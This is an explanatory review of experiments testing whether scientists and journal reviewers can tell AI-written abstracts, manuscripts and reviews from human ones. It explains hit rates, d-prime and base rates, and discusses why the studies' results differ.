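# Whether expert reviewers can recognize AI-written research prose

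## What is being tested when a reader is asked whether AI wrote a text?

Language models are AI systems that produce text, and the best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, scientists have used them to draft and reword abstracts, papers, grant proposals and peer reviews (the assessments that journals and conferences collect from other scientists before deciding what to publish). Many experiments have tested whether expert readers notice. Researchers mix human and AI texts, hide who wrote them, and count how often readers correctly identify which are which. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) counted at least 16 new studies of this kind in the first three months of 2026, including tests with images and voices.

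The answer matters to journals and conferences that want to police undisclosed AI use, because authors rarely admit to using AI. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* reports on an analysis of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023, of which 76 disclosed an AI writing tool. The answer also matters to anyone who has experts score AI and human research side by side without knowing which is which, as four physicists did with research proposals in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026). A reviewer who works out whether a person or an AI wrote the text (researchers call this unblinding) may score the author instead of the work.

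### Generated text and edited text

"AI-written" can mean either AI-generated or AI-edited. A language model drafts AI-generated text from a title, some notes or a full paper. AI-edited text is a person's draft that a model has reworded.

Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, quantify the difference with an edit ratio. This is the number of words one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the human draft into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer text. A model that replaces 60 words in a 200-word abstract produces a ratio of 0.3. Unedited human text scores 0, and they assign a 1 to anything a model generated.

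They then measured 14 features of style, such as the variety of the vocabulary and the share of punctuation. Vocabulary variety was about two standard deviations higher in the generated texts than in the human ones, but editing raised it only slightly. A simple classifier built on the 14 features ranked a random generated text as more AI-like than a random human text 97% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When it compared edited texts with human ones, the figure was 80%. EditLens, a detector that works on the raw text, reached 97% on that second comparison, so editing does leave traces. These are largely different from the traces in generated text, so a reader who has learned to spot generated prose may have learned little about spotting edited prose.

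The edit ratio also doesn't measure whose ideas the text contains. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, built peer reviews at five levels of human involvement, from fully human to fully generated. At one intermediate level, a model received the key points of a human review, about 163 words on average, and expanded them into about 679 words, so it wrote most of the sentences but the opinions came from a person. Saha and colleagues think "mixed" is the best label for these reviews, yet count them as violations when they score detection software. That seems defensible, though not counting them as violations would be too.

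Institutions draw the line between AI editing and AI writing in different places. The STM Association's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), written for publishers, classifies significant rewriting by AI as "drafting", the same category as text generated from a prompt. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, required papers in one of its 2026 tracks to be substantially human-written. Its organisers considered large changes of wording borderline permissible if the author's claims stayed the same, and conceded that the terms of their policy are "inherently ambiguous". NeurIPS (2026) reports that they still rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, without review. An earlier policy page from the publisher Springer Nature, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, exempted AI copy editing from disclosure, but its current *AI Guidance for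 Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* tells authors to declare it.

AI help is too common for experimenters to ignore these as borderline cases. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates that by December 2025 about 89% of open-access biomedical papers, and 68% of their abstracts, showed signs of AI-assisted writing or editing. The method detects AI use anywhere in a paper, so a paper with one reworded paragraph counts the same as one drafted entirely by a model. For most recent papers in that field, the question "did AI write this?" therefore has no clear yes-or-no answer. To mark readers' answers right or wrong, an experimenter has to assemble texts with a known history.

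### The usual experiment

Gao, Howard and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*, ran an early test that many later studies resemble. They took 50 abstracts from five leading medical journals and had ChatGPT write 50 more from only the title and journal of each article, so it had to invent the results. Four reviewers from biomedical laboratories each received 25 abstracts and marked each one as original or generated. A coin toss decided which reviewer in each pair saw the original and which saw the generated version.

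The reviewers did not know the source of any given abstract, but they knew that some were written by people and some by AI. This is normal in such studies, so the experiment tests how well readers detect AI text when they are already suspicious. Gao and colleagues caution that a reviewer outside the experiment might not recognise the same abstracts. It is hard to say how much suspicion helps, but Ramos describes a small study of chat conversations in which people who had been warned that their partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people without the warning.

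Some experimenters hide more than the source of each text. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), a reader judged 120 introductions to research papers without knowing what proportion were AI-written or which two introductions belonged to the same paper. Both precautions are sensible, because a reader who knows that exactly half the texts are AI-written can reason by elimination.

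Researchers need to choose the human texts as carefully as the AI ones, ideally from before ChatGPT's release. Gao and colleagues used journal issues from late November and December 2022, whose articles would have been written before authors had access to it, and Saha and colleagues used reviews from 2017 and earlier. In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) showed eight urologists 60 abstracts, made up of 15 published ones and three AI versions of each, which current models wrote from the body of the paper. The published abstracts, however, date from 2025 and 2026. If the 68% estimate for biomedical abstracts held for this small sample, about ten of the 15 "human" abstracts would have had some help from a model. A urologist who noticed that help and answered "AI" would have been marked wrong.

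Old texts also have a drawback. A reader may remember a published abstract or notice that its topic is dated, and can then infer that a person wrote it without any skill at recognising AI prose.

Readers get one of three tasks, most often judging a single text at a time, as in the studies by Gao and Hack.

In the pair task, readers see two texts, one human and one AI, and pick out the AI one. *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* used this task, giving each participant two pairs, each with a medical student's term paper and a ChatGPT text on the same subject. Readers who suspect every text gain no advantage, because they can choose only one text from each pair.

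The third task, sorting texts into human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated, fits how scientists now write better than the other two tasks do. Developers of detection software already use it, although *MixDetect* (2026) argues that even three labels are too coarse and that software should measure how much of each passage a model changed. *Human-Written vs AI-Generated Texts in Orthopedic Academic Literature* tested human readers on all three kinds of text, but they scored the texts on a rating scale instead of sorting them. Its 25 abstracts were five originals, ten AI rewrites of those originals and ten newly generated texts.

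### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and d-prime

Two rates measure how well a reader judges single texts. The hit rate is the share of AI-generated texts that the reader correctly calls AI. The false-alarm rate is the share of human-written texts that the reader wrongly calls AI. Gao's reviewers caught 34 of 50 generated abstracts and wrongly flagged 7 of 50 originals, for a hit rate of 68% and a false-alarm rate of 14%. Some studies, including *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), call these the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Medical papers often call the hit rate "sensitivity", which can cause confusion because psychologists use the same word for d-prime, defined below.

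Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Gao's reviewers got 77 out of 100 right. The natural comparison is with chance, which is 50% for a reader who tosses a coin for each text. But accuracy also depends on the mix of human and AI texts. In Hack's study, three quarters of the abstracts were AI-generated, so a urologist who answered "AI" every time would have scored 75%. The urologists in the study were right in about 53% of the cases where they gave a definite answer.

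Accuracy also doesn't show whether a reader tends to mistake human texts for AI or AI texts for human. In a hypothetical example, Ada and Ben each judge 50 AI-generated and 50 human texts. Ada, the more suspicious reader, flags 45 of the AI texts and 20 of the human ones. Ben flags 30 of the AI texts and 5 of the human ones. Both get 75 answers right, but Ada wrongly flags four times as many human texts as Ben, and he misses four times as many AI texts as she does.

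Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study perception, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the leaning toward one answer. Suppose every text gives the reader some impression of how AI-like it is, and the reader says "AI" whenever the impression passes a certain threshold. Human texts produce a bell curve of impressions. AI texts produce another, centred somewhat higher if the reader has any skill. D-prime is the distance between the two centres, in standard deviations:

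d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reader who only guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates, and therefore a d-prime of zero.

For Ada, with rates of 90% and 40%, the result is 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53. For Ben, with 60% and 10%, it is 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53. They are equally good at telling the texts apart and differ only in where they set the threshold. The same formula gives about 1.55 for Gao's reviewers and about 0.3 for Hack's urologists. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) reports values of 0.77 and 0.27 for two tasks in which people tried to tell human responses from GPT-5's.

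The formula gives no finite value when a reader makes no mistakes, because z(100%) is infinite. Researchers therefore adjust the counts slightly. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of texts, and does the same for false alarms. Ten hits out of ten become 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. With so few texts, the correction has a large effect on the result, so a d-prime based on a handful of judgments is not very reliable.

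D-prime also explains why percentages from different tasks can't be compared directly. Under the standard model, a reader with a d-prime of 1.55 and no bias toward either answer gets 78% of single texts right but 86% of pairs. The reader is equally skilled in both tasks but scores higher on pairs because each one provides two texts to compare.

### What a flag is worth

An editor usually wants to know how likely a paper is to be AI-generated when a reader flags it. None of these measures gives that probability, which depends on the base rate, the share of papers in the pool that are AI-generated.

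Gao's reviewers flagged about 70% of AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged about 15% of human-written ones. If a reader with those rates saw 100 papers, 20 of them AI-generated, they would flag 14 of the AI-generated papers and 12 of the 80 human-written ones. Only 14 of the 26 flagged papers, or 54%, would be AI-generated.

If only 5 of the 100 papers are AI-generated, the reader flags on average 3.5 of them and about 14 of the 95 human papers, so a flag is right 20% of the time. The table also includes an even split of AI and human papers, which experimenters tend to favour.

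| AI-generated papers in 100 | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 7.5 | 82% | 78% |
| 20 | 14 | 12 | 54% | 82% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 20% | 84% |

The reader's skill is the same in every row. Accuracy rises slightly even as the flags become useless, because most of the papers are human-written and the reader is right about most of those. A good score in an experiment where half the papers are AI-written is therefore weak support for letting the same reader screen papers for a journal.

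The base rate depends on what counts as AI-written. If any AI help counts, most recent biomedical papers qualify, and a reader who flags one will seldom be wrong. If only papers that a model drafted outright count, the base rate must be lower, but the estimate from Holzwarth and colleagues doesn't show by how much.

Small error rates also matter when there are many reviews to check. NeurIPS collected more than 75,000 peer reviews in 2025, and Saha and colleagues calculate that a false-alarm rate of just 0.1% could mean 75 wrongful accusations of misconduct. Two commercial detectors labelled roughly 3% of merely polished reviews as AI, and at that rate the number would be 2,250.

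## How often do scientists and journal reviewers get it right?

In studies of surgeons, physicians, linguists and decision scientists, the share of correct answers ranged from 39% to 79%. Some of that range comes from differences in the mix of human and AI texts, which affects accuracy but not d-prime. A few panels did well by d-prime, but the eight urologists who read text from the most recent models did only slightly better than guessing.

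### Early tests with ChatGPT and Bard

The four reviewers in Gao and colleagues' experiment had a d-prime of about 1.55, which still puts them among the better performers. They were members of the study team, so they may have cared more about the task than an ordinary reviewer. The task was also easier with the December 2022 version of ChatGPT, because only 8 of its 50 abstracts used the headings of the journal named in the prompt. A regular reader of *JAMA* or the *Lancet* could have caught some of the other 42 by their format alone. Even so, the reviewers found the task surprisingly hard.

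A larger panel did much worse in the same year. Neuroscience News' *AI vs. Human Writing* reports that the linguists J. Elliott Casal and Matthew Kessler asked 72 reviewers from leading linguistics journals to each judge whether four research abstracts were written by people or by ChatGPT. The reviewers were right 38.9% of the time. None got all four right, and 13% got all four wrong.

If the reviewers had to choose between "human" and "AI", this result is worse than guessing. If 72 people tossed a coin for each of four texts, four or five should get all four right, and the chance that nobody would is about 1%. People who score this far below chance may have noticed a real difference between human and AI writing but mistaken which was which. Or a few untypical abstracts may have misled most of the reviewers, which can easily happen when each one sees only four.

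In *Assessing the Reproducibility of the Structured Abstracts Generated by ChatGPT and Bard*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2024) used Gao and colleagues' exact prompt to generate abstracts from the titles of 60 spine surgery papers. They used ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and Bard, the Google chatbot that later became Gemini. Eight spine specialists with more than ten years of experience, all of them journal reviewers, each judged 30 abstracts. They caught 62 of 128 AI abstracts (48%) and wrongly flagged 49 of 112 human ones (44%). Their d-prime was 0.12, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

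This study is easy to misquote. The "sensitivity" of 56.3% that Kim and colleagues report is the share of human abstracts that the surgeons recognised as human, because they treat human authorship as the thing to detect. Their summary also gives the share of AI abstracts recognised as 55.9% (62 out of 128), but 62 out of 128 is 48.4%. The 55.9% is the share of the surgeons' "AI" answers that were right. The headline accuracy of 53.8% also looks like an error. The surgeons gave 125 right answers out of 240, or 52%, while 53.8% is the share of abstracts that they called human.

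Conference reviewers in decision research found AI-written abstracts much easier to recognize. In *Evaluating science*, Shcherbiak, Habibnia and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment during the actual review process for a 2023 conference in Vienna. They had GPT-3.5 invent 20 abstracts, one for each subfield, and added one to the real submissions assigned to each of the 217 reviewers who had agreed to take part. The reviewers rated how likely each abstract was to be AI-generated, from 0 to 10. The invented abstracts averaged 6.69 and the real ones 2.73.

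One can turn those ratings into a rough d-prime by dividing the gap of about 4 points by the typical spread of the ratings, about 2.6 points. The result is 1.5, almost the same as for Gao's reviewers. (The averages appear to include ratings by GPT-4, which the researchers also tried out as a reviewer and which rated both kinds of abstract about the same. Without it the gap would be slightly wider.)

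Reviewers would probably do worse in ordinary circumstances. These reviewers had signed up knowing that exactly one of their four abstracts came from an AI, so a reviewer who felt sure one was AI-written could rule out the other three. The model was also given only the name of a subfield, with no real study to describe.

### Later studies, including whole manuscripts

*Identification of ChatGPT-Generated Abstracts Within Shoulder and Elbow Surgery Poses a Challenge* (Stadler, Sudah and colleagues, 2025) repeated the title-only design with 25 articles from 2023 and eight peer reviewers, each with at least five years of experience. The reviewers correctly identified 62% of ChatGPT's abstracts and mistook 38% of the originals for AI, for a d-prime of 0.61. They mostly cited unrealistic data when they were right about an AI abstract, and writing style when they mistook an original for AI. So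 some of their success came from checking the science, and they would have had less to catch if the model had been given the real results.

Helgeson and colleagues published a randomized survey on medical manuscripts in *Mayo Clinic Proceedings* in the same year. ScienceUpFirst, an initiative against misinformation, says readers found the AI and human manuscripts "almost indistinguishable", while Hack and colleagues, in their urology paper, call the accuracy intermediate. Both descriptions fit a panel that did slightly better than chance.

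Kessler expected longer texts to be easier to judge, because a model writing more pages is more likely to make things up. The results so far are mixed. In a 2026 study by Jain, included in Ramos's review, 20 experienced oral and maxillofacial surgeons read full manuscripts of about 2,500 words, some written by ChatGPT-4, and were right 54% of the time.

In *Artificial intelligence as author*, Öztürk, Karahan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o produce an entire study. The model invented data for about 1,000 cardiac arrest patients, analysed them and wrote a paper of roughly 1,500 words, which it revised four times after researchers pointed out departures from a reporting checklist. Fourteen people who had reviewed or edited for indexed journals then assessed the manuscript, knowing that it might be AI-generated. When the researchers later told them that it was and asked whether they had noticed,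 three said yes.

That 21% may be too high, since reviewers could be tempted to claim afterward that they had noticed. It could also be too low, because they were assessing the paper and nobody had asked them to judge who wrote it. The experiment used only one manuscript, with no human-written one for comparison, so it gives no false-alarm rate. We can't tell whether the three reviewers who noticed could recognize AI writing or would have suspected a human-written paper too.

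Seven ear, nose and throat specialists did far better with full review articles. In *Blinded by the Bot* (2026), Hack, Attal and colleagues gave them ten articles on two topics: two published, four written by GPT-4.0 and four by Gemini 2.0. The specialists correctly identified 93% of the human articles, or 13 of 14 judgments, along with half of the GPT articles and 86% of the Gemini ones. That gives a d-prime of about 1.5 for GPT and 2.5 for Gemini. With so few judgments, one more mistake on a human article would have lowered both values by 0.4. Gemini had fabricated 24% of its references, which a specialist who knows the literature might well notice.

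The same panel of specialists was correct about 73% of the time. Although they could clearly tell many of the articles apart, they would have scored higher, at 80%, by calling every article AI-written.

*The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews* (2026) reports the highest accuracy in any of these studies. Three experienced liver surgeons read 14 short review articles, one from each of ten AI text generators and four surgeons in training, and correctly judged whether they were AI-written 78.6% of the time. If each surgeon judged every text, they gave 33 right answers out of 42, only three more than they would have given by calling every text AI-written. They also had help from the references. All the references in the human texts were listed in the medical database PubMed, compared with 46% of those in the AI texts.

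The more recent results for abstracts are poor. AL-Rawas, Abdul Qader and colleagues (2026) found in *Human versus artificial intelligence* that six dental academics with at most two years of experience had difficulty telling 75 original abstracts from 75 ChatGPT ones. In an otolaryngology study that Hack also led, 20 clinicians read abstracts by people and by four language models and were right 44.7% of the time. They were wrong more often about the human abstracts than about the AI ones.

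### The urology study

Hack's October 2026 urology study is the most informative of the recent ones. It used newer models than the other experiments, and the models wrote from the real paper, so readers could not rely on invented results to identify the AI's text.

Hack and colleagues removed the titles, authors and journal names from their 15 papers. On 26 and 27 April 2026, they gave the body of each paper to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, using the ordinary chat interfaces with web search switched off. They told all three models to write an abstract of 230 to 250 words in four sections, using only numbers from the text. They kept the first answer each time, unedited. They also relabelled the headings of the published abstracts to match, which removed a formatting clue that Gao's reviewers may have had.

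The eight urologists, seven of them still in training, read all 60 abstracts in the same shuffled order. For each one they answered "human", "AI" or "unsure" and rated their confidence and the abstract's quality. Of the 480 judgments, 14 were "unsure", and Hack and colleagues left these out of the main results.

The urologists recognised 49.3% of the AI abstracts and 62.4% of the human ones. Hack and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant (p = 0.011), but a tendency to answer "human" is enough to produce it. The urologists answered "AI" for 49.3% of the AI abstracts and 37.6% of the human ones, which gives the d-prime of 0.30. The 95% confidence interval would run from 0.03 to 0.57 if every judgment were independent, but the same eight people made all the judgments, so the true interval is probably wider. The urologists probably had a little skill at telling the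 abstracts apart, but the data don't rule out that they had none.

Whatever skill they had did not extend to Claude:

| Who wrote the abstract | Share that readers called AI | D-prime against the human abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 37.6% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9% | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 0.49 |

GPT-5.5's abstracts contained about 66 numbers on average, roughly twice as many as those by humans or the other models. Hack and colleagues suggest that this made them seem mechanical, which would also explain why they got the lowest quality ratings.

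The result for Claude held up when the researchers dropped the one urologist who had given most of the "unsure" answers, but the results for GPT-5.5 and Gemini changed. With all eight readers, accuracy on those two models' abstracts did not differ significantly from accuracy on human ones, but with seven it did. The ranking of the models is therefore less certain than the table makes it look. Hack and colleagues cite the otolaryngology study as support, since Claude was also among the models that readers there most often took for human and Grok was by far the easiest to spot. They call the two studies independent, although both have the same lead author and a nearly identical design.

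The urologists were no more accurate when they felt confident. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for more than half of their definite answers. Those answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 53% for the less confident ones.

The urologists did not agree with each other either. Hack and colleagues found a Fleiss' kappa of −0.009, where 1 means all readers gave the same answers and 0 means they agreed no more often than they would by chance. This is about what one should expect from readers with so little skill, since the small differences in the table would by themselves produce a kappa of only about 0.02. But it counts against the idea that the urologists all fell for the same misleading signs, because they would then have given the same wrong answers.

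HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher, reports on a survey on foot and ankle research in which individual readers were inconsistent in their own judgments. The researchers compared the task to a coin toss. Agreement is higher when the AI texts are easier to spot. In Shcherbiak's experiment, two reviewers' AI ratings of the same abstract had a correlation of 0.33.

The human abstracts in the urology study ranged from 135 to 572 words, and the AI ones only from 241 to 377. A reader could have guessed that a very short or very long abstract was human, which would make the urologists look better at recognizing AI writing than they are. But some of the "human" abstracts may have been written with AI help, which would have the opposite effect.

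### Comparing the panels

The next table puts the studies side by side. A dash means that the published figures don't yield the number.

| Study | Readers | AI texts | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | D-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 4 biomedical researchers | Abstracts, ChatGPT (December 2022) | 68% | 14% | 77% | 1.55 |
| Casal and Kessler | 72 linguistics reviewers | Abstracts, ChatGPT | – | – | 39% | – |
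| Shcherbiak and colleagues | 217 conference reviewers | Abstracts, GPT-3.5 | – | – | – | about 1.5 |
| Kim and colleagues | 8 spine specialists | Abstracts, GPT-3.5 and Bard | 48% | 44% | 52% | 0.12 |
| Stadler and colleagues | 8 peer reviewers in surgery | Abstracts, ChatGPT | 62% | 38% | 62% | 0.61 |
| Öztürk and colleagues | 14 reviewers and editors | One manuscript, GPT-4o | 21% | – | – | – |
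| Jain | 20 surgeons | Manuscripts, ChatGPT-4 | – | – | 54% | – |
| Hack and colleagues, review articles | 7 otolaryngologists | Articles, GPT-4.0 and Gemini 2.0 | 68% | 7% | 73% | 1.9 |
| Hack, otolaryngology abstracts | 20 clinicians | Abstracts, four models | – | – | 45% | – |
| Hack and colleagues, urology | 8 urologists | Abstracts, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash | 49% | 38% | 53% | 0.30 |

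The age of the model can't fully explain the differences in the table. The score was 1.55 with the first ChatGPT and 0.30 with the models of 2026, a drop too large to be chance. If every judgment is counted as independent, the 95% interval for Gao's reviewers is 1.0 to 2.1, well above that of the urologists. But the spine specialists read abstracts by GPT-3.5 and Bard, from the same prompt that Gao used and only five months later, and did no better than the urologists did three years on. The specialists who did best of all read their articles long after that.

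A study's publication date is also a poor guide to which models it tested. The papers by Jain and by Hack on review articles came out in 2026 but tested GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0. Apart from the urology study, there is very little evidence on how well experts recognize writing from the models that scientists now use.

Detection software often did better than human reviewers on the same material, which suggests that the AI abstracts contained detectable traces and that the reviewers missed many of them. In Kim's study, ZeroGPT correctly flagged 75% of the AI abstracts and wrongly flagged 22% of the human ones. Its d-prime was 1.4, compared with 0.12 for the specialists. GPTZero classified 90% of the dental abstracts correctly, and it also did better than the human reviewers in Shcherbiak's experiment.

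### Do experts beat chance at all?

Ramos concludes that people in general do not recognise AI content reliably better than chance. His systematic review of 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, on text, images and voices, draws on 34 accuracy estimates. Only 8 are significantly above 50%. Of the 24 estimates for text, only 2 are, and neither concerns scientific writing.

The trouble is how Ramos decides what counts as significantly above 50%. He puts a 95% confidence interval around each study's accuracy and uses the number of readers as the sample size, however many texts each of them judged. A reader who gets 40 out of 50 right counts as much as one who gets a single text right 80% of the time, whatever that would mean. With the type of interval Ramos uses (a Wilson interval), a panel of n readers beats chance only if

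accuracy > 0.5 + 0.98/√n

A panel of 20 readers needs a score of 72% to pass, and a panel of eight needs 85%. With three readers or fewer, the passing score is above 100%, so even a perfect panel would fail.

In one study in the review, two raters of applicants to a physical therapy program picked out AI-generated personal statements. They were 97% and 99% accurate and agreed almost perfectly. But with a sample size of two, the interval runs from about 33% to 100%, so Ramos's method does not count them as better than chance. Seven of the text studies had eight readers or fewer. Gao's experiment is too old for the review, but its four reviewers would have needed 99% accuracy to count as better than chance by that method. They got 77 out of 100 right, a score that random guessing would reach less than once in a million tries.

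Ramos made this choice because most of the studies report only a pooled percentage, so he could not work out how much individual readers varied. Counting every judgment as independent would also be wrong, and would make the results look more certain than they are. In the urology study, Hack and colleagues handle this better by using a statistical model that accounts for differences among readers and among abstracts, which requires the individual answers.

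His broader conclusion also rests on larger studies. In one, 151 consumers were 53% accurate on restaurant reviews, and in another, 60 trainee teachers scored 50% on school essays. Sample size is unlikely to explain those results, but neither study tested researchers or research prose. Only three of the 30 studies are about academic prose by and for researchers or lecturers: Stadler's, Jain's, and one on excerpts in the style of German theses.

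Ramos gives an average accuracy of 58% for a somewhat wider group of seven studies, which adds school essays and personal statements. Those studies had 178 readers in total. By his formula, a panel of that size needs a little over 57% to beat chance, so these readers narrowly exceeded that threshold even on his strict count.

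## Why do the studies disagree so much?

The studies in Ramos's review were too different for him to average their results. Accuracy ranged from 28%, for language instructors trying to spot machine translations, to 100%, for two poetry critics. It varied almost as much for research abstracts alone. In two experiments from 2023, three orthopaedics professors got 32% right and eight experts in scientific writing got 93%. A gap of 60 points is too large to be due to chance, even though small panels produce erratic scores.

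### What the model had to work with

A model given only a title has to invent the study, and unrealistic data made many of the AI abstracts in Stadler's experiment recognizable. Abstracts should be harder to spot when the model has the whole paper and doesn't need to invent anything. The urology study, with its 53% accuracy, is consistent with this.

The 93% result, which does not fit with the others, comes from Cheng, Tsai and colleagues (2023), *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts*. They removed the abstracts from 30 basic-research papers from three journals and gave the rest of each paper to ChatPDF, a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answers questions about documents. They asked it to write an abstract for each paper in the journal's format. Eight experts with 16 to 29 years of research experience then rated the abstracts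 and said which ones people had written. The experts made 480 quality ratings but only 240 identifications, so they apparently made one choice for each pair of human and AI abstracts.

The experts had read each paper first, so they could check which abstract represented it better. The AI-written abstracts scored 4.7 out of 10 for quality, against 8.1 for the originals, and three of the 30 contained wrong conclusions.

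The AI abstracts also had the wrong proportions. In the *Genome Biology* set, ChatPDF's results sections averaged 66 words, compared with 136 for the human ones. In the *Nature* set, which has no headings, its whole abstracts averaged 143 words, compared with 208 for the human ones. The table uses these averages and their spread to estimate how often a reader would identify the AI text correctly by always choosing the shorter one. For abstracts with headings, the estimate uses only the results section.

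| Journal | Format | Experts' accuracy | Estimated accuracy from word counts alone | Quality gap (points out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Biological Psychiatry* | Four headings | 84% | 89% | 2.3 |
| *Genome Biology* | Three headings | 96% | 98% | 3.4 |
| *Nature* | No headings | 100% | 95% | 4.3 |

The estimates are rough because they assume bell-shaped distributions and rest on ten papers per journal. There is no evidence that the experts used length. But a reader who knew nothing about biology or AI prose could have scored about as well by length alone, so the 93% is weak evidence that the experts recognised AI writing.

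Cheng and colleagues think the model struggled with specialised preclinical research. That seems plausible, because accuracy was only 78% in the group's earlier experiment, which also supplied full texts but used psychiatric papers. Supplying the full paper helps only if the model can use it well, which GPT-3.5 often could not do.

Readers can also recognize text from better models in some cases. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* used Claude Opus 4.8 to write introductions to linguistics papers, roughly matching a target length. The model was given the body of each article and the works cited in the original introduction. One student from outside the project judged 60 of these introductions and the 60 originals, one at a time, and got 108 of the 120 right. The student mistook six AI introductions for human ones and six human introductions for AI ones,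 for a d-prime of 2.6, well above the urologists' 0.3.

This reader had help that the urologists lacked. The researchers supplied a guide to how scholars usually build an introduction, along with a summary of how the models' introductions differed from the human ones. They based that summary on a collection that included the test texts, so some of its hints may work less well on other papers. The result also comes from only one reader, so it doesn't show how a typical reader would do with the same briefing.

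Detection also depended on the instructions given to the model. For half of the AI introductions, the researchers gave Claude the same guide and told it to plan its argument accordingly. The student caught all 30 of those, compared with 24 of the 30 written without it. With the guide, Claude followed the standard pattern more rigidly than human authors do, which made its text easier to recognise.

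### How much there is to read

More text gives a reader more chances to notice signs of AI writing, and one small study seems to show the benefit directly. Abani, Volk and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT and scientific papers in veterinary neurology*, ran three tests with 13 specialists. Each test paired a published manuscript with one that ChatGPT had written on the same subject from a topic, keywords, a journal name and a short description of the author. The specialists first tried to pick out the AI manuscript from the abstracts alone, then answered again after reading the introductions and reference lists.

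| Subject | Right after the abstracts | Right after the introductions and references |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs that detect COVID by scent | 4 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| A form of meningitis in dogs | 7 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Cannabinoid receptors in epilepsy | 4 of 13 | 9 of 13 |

Over the three tests, the specialists' score rose from 15 out of 39 to 28 out of 39. They could also answer that they were unable to tell, which did not count as right, so the first score of 38% does not necessarily mean they did worse than guessing.

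Longer prose does not explain the whole improvement, because the experimenters also in effect gave the specialists a clue in the references. When Abani and colleagues asked ChatGPT for 15 references, it returned only advice to consult a database, so they asked for 15 fictitious ones and got them. One specialist gave the "generic references" as the only reason for a correct choice, since the names Davis, Johnson and Smith looked a bit random. The specialists had to judge the references from memory because the rules forbade them to look anything up.

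Their other comments also support this. Some found the AI manuscripts wordy and superficial, but others thought the English was better than in the human ones. In the meningitis test, one specialist objected that the AI abstract opened with a claim about severe complications that no neurologist would put first. That objection was about medicine, so a fluent style would not have hidden the problem.

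False references don't always help readers recognise AI writing, though. The AI texts in the liver-surgery experiment had many of them, and *The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews* treats referencing as a key difference between the texts that passed as human and those that did not. Among reviews that at least one surgeon took for human, 67% of references were in PubMed, compared with 48% for the reviews that surgeons recognised as AI. But the 67% includes the four human reviews, whose references were all listed. Without those four, the figure for the six AI reviews that fooled at least one surgeon is about 45%, about the same as the 46% for AI reviews in general. The surgeons apparently made little use of the clue, and GPT-4's review fooled all three of them.

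Whole manuscripts have not been reliably easier than abstracts either. Jain's surgeons were right 54% of the time on texts of about 2,500 words. In the experiment by Öztürk and colleagues, only three of the 14 reviewers said they had noticed anything, although GPT-4o's manuscript came with 20 references. None of these studies separated style from content, which would require giving some readers an AI text with false references and others the same text with correct ones.

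### Single texts and pairs

We can use the model behind d-prime (d′) to derive how much easier it is to judge pairs than single texts. In this model, impressions of human texts follow a bell curve centred on 0 and impressions of AI texts follow one centred on d′, each with a standard deviation of 1.

A reader who judges single texts without leaning either way puts the threshold halfway between the centres, at d′/2. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AI text then lands above the threshold with probability Φ(d′/2), and a human text lands below it with the same probability. So:

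accuracy on single texts = Φ(d′/2)

With a pair, the reader needs no threshold and simply picks the text that seems more AI-like. The difference between the two impressions is d′ on average. Its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. The reader is right whenever the difference is above zero:

accuracy on pairs = Φ(d′/√2)

An unbiased reader scores at most about eight percentage points higher when choosing between two texts than when judging one text alone. If Cheng's experts did choose within pairs, their 93% corresponds to about 86% on single texts. The choice of task therefore explains only a little of the disagreement between studies.

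One experiment used both tasks, so we can test the formulas on it. Ozkara, Boutet and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Editorials in Radiology*, had GPT-4 write 16 editorials from summaries of published ones. Six experienced editors judged the texts one at a time and were right 58% of the time. That accuracy implies a d-prime of 0.40, which predicts 61% correct on pairs. The editors got 70% of pairs right, which would require a d-prime of 0.74.

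A bias toward answering "human" or "AI" could in principle explain the gap, because it lowers accuracy on single texts but not on pairs. However, the bias would have to be extreme. With a d-prime of 0.74, the editors would score 58% on single texts only if they mistook about 77% of the AI editorials for human and only 7% of the human ones for AI, or were equally biased the other way.

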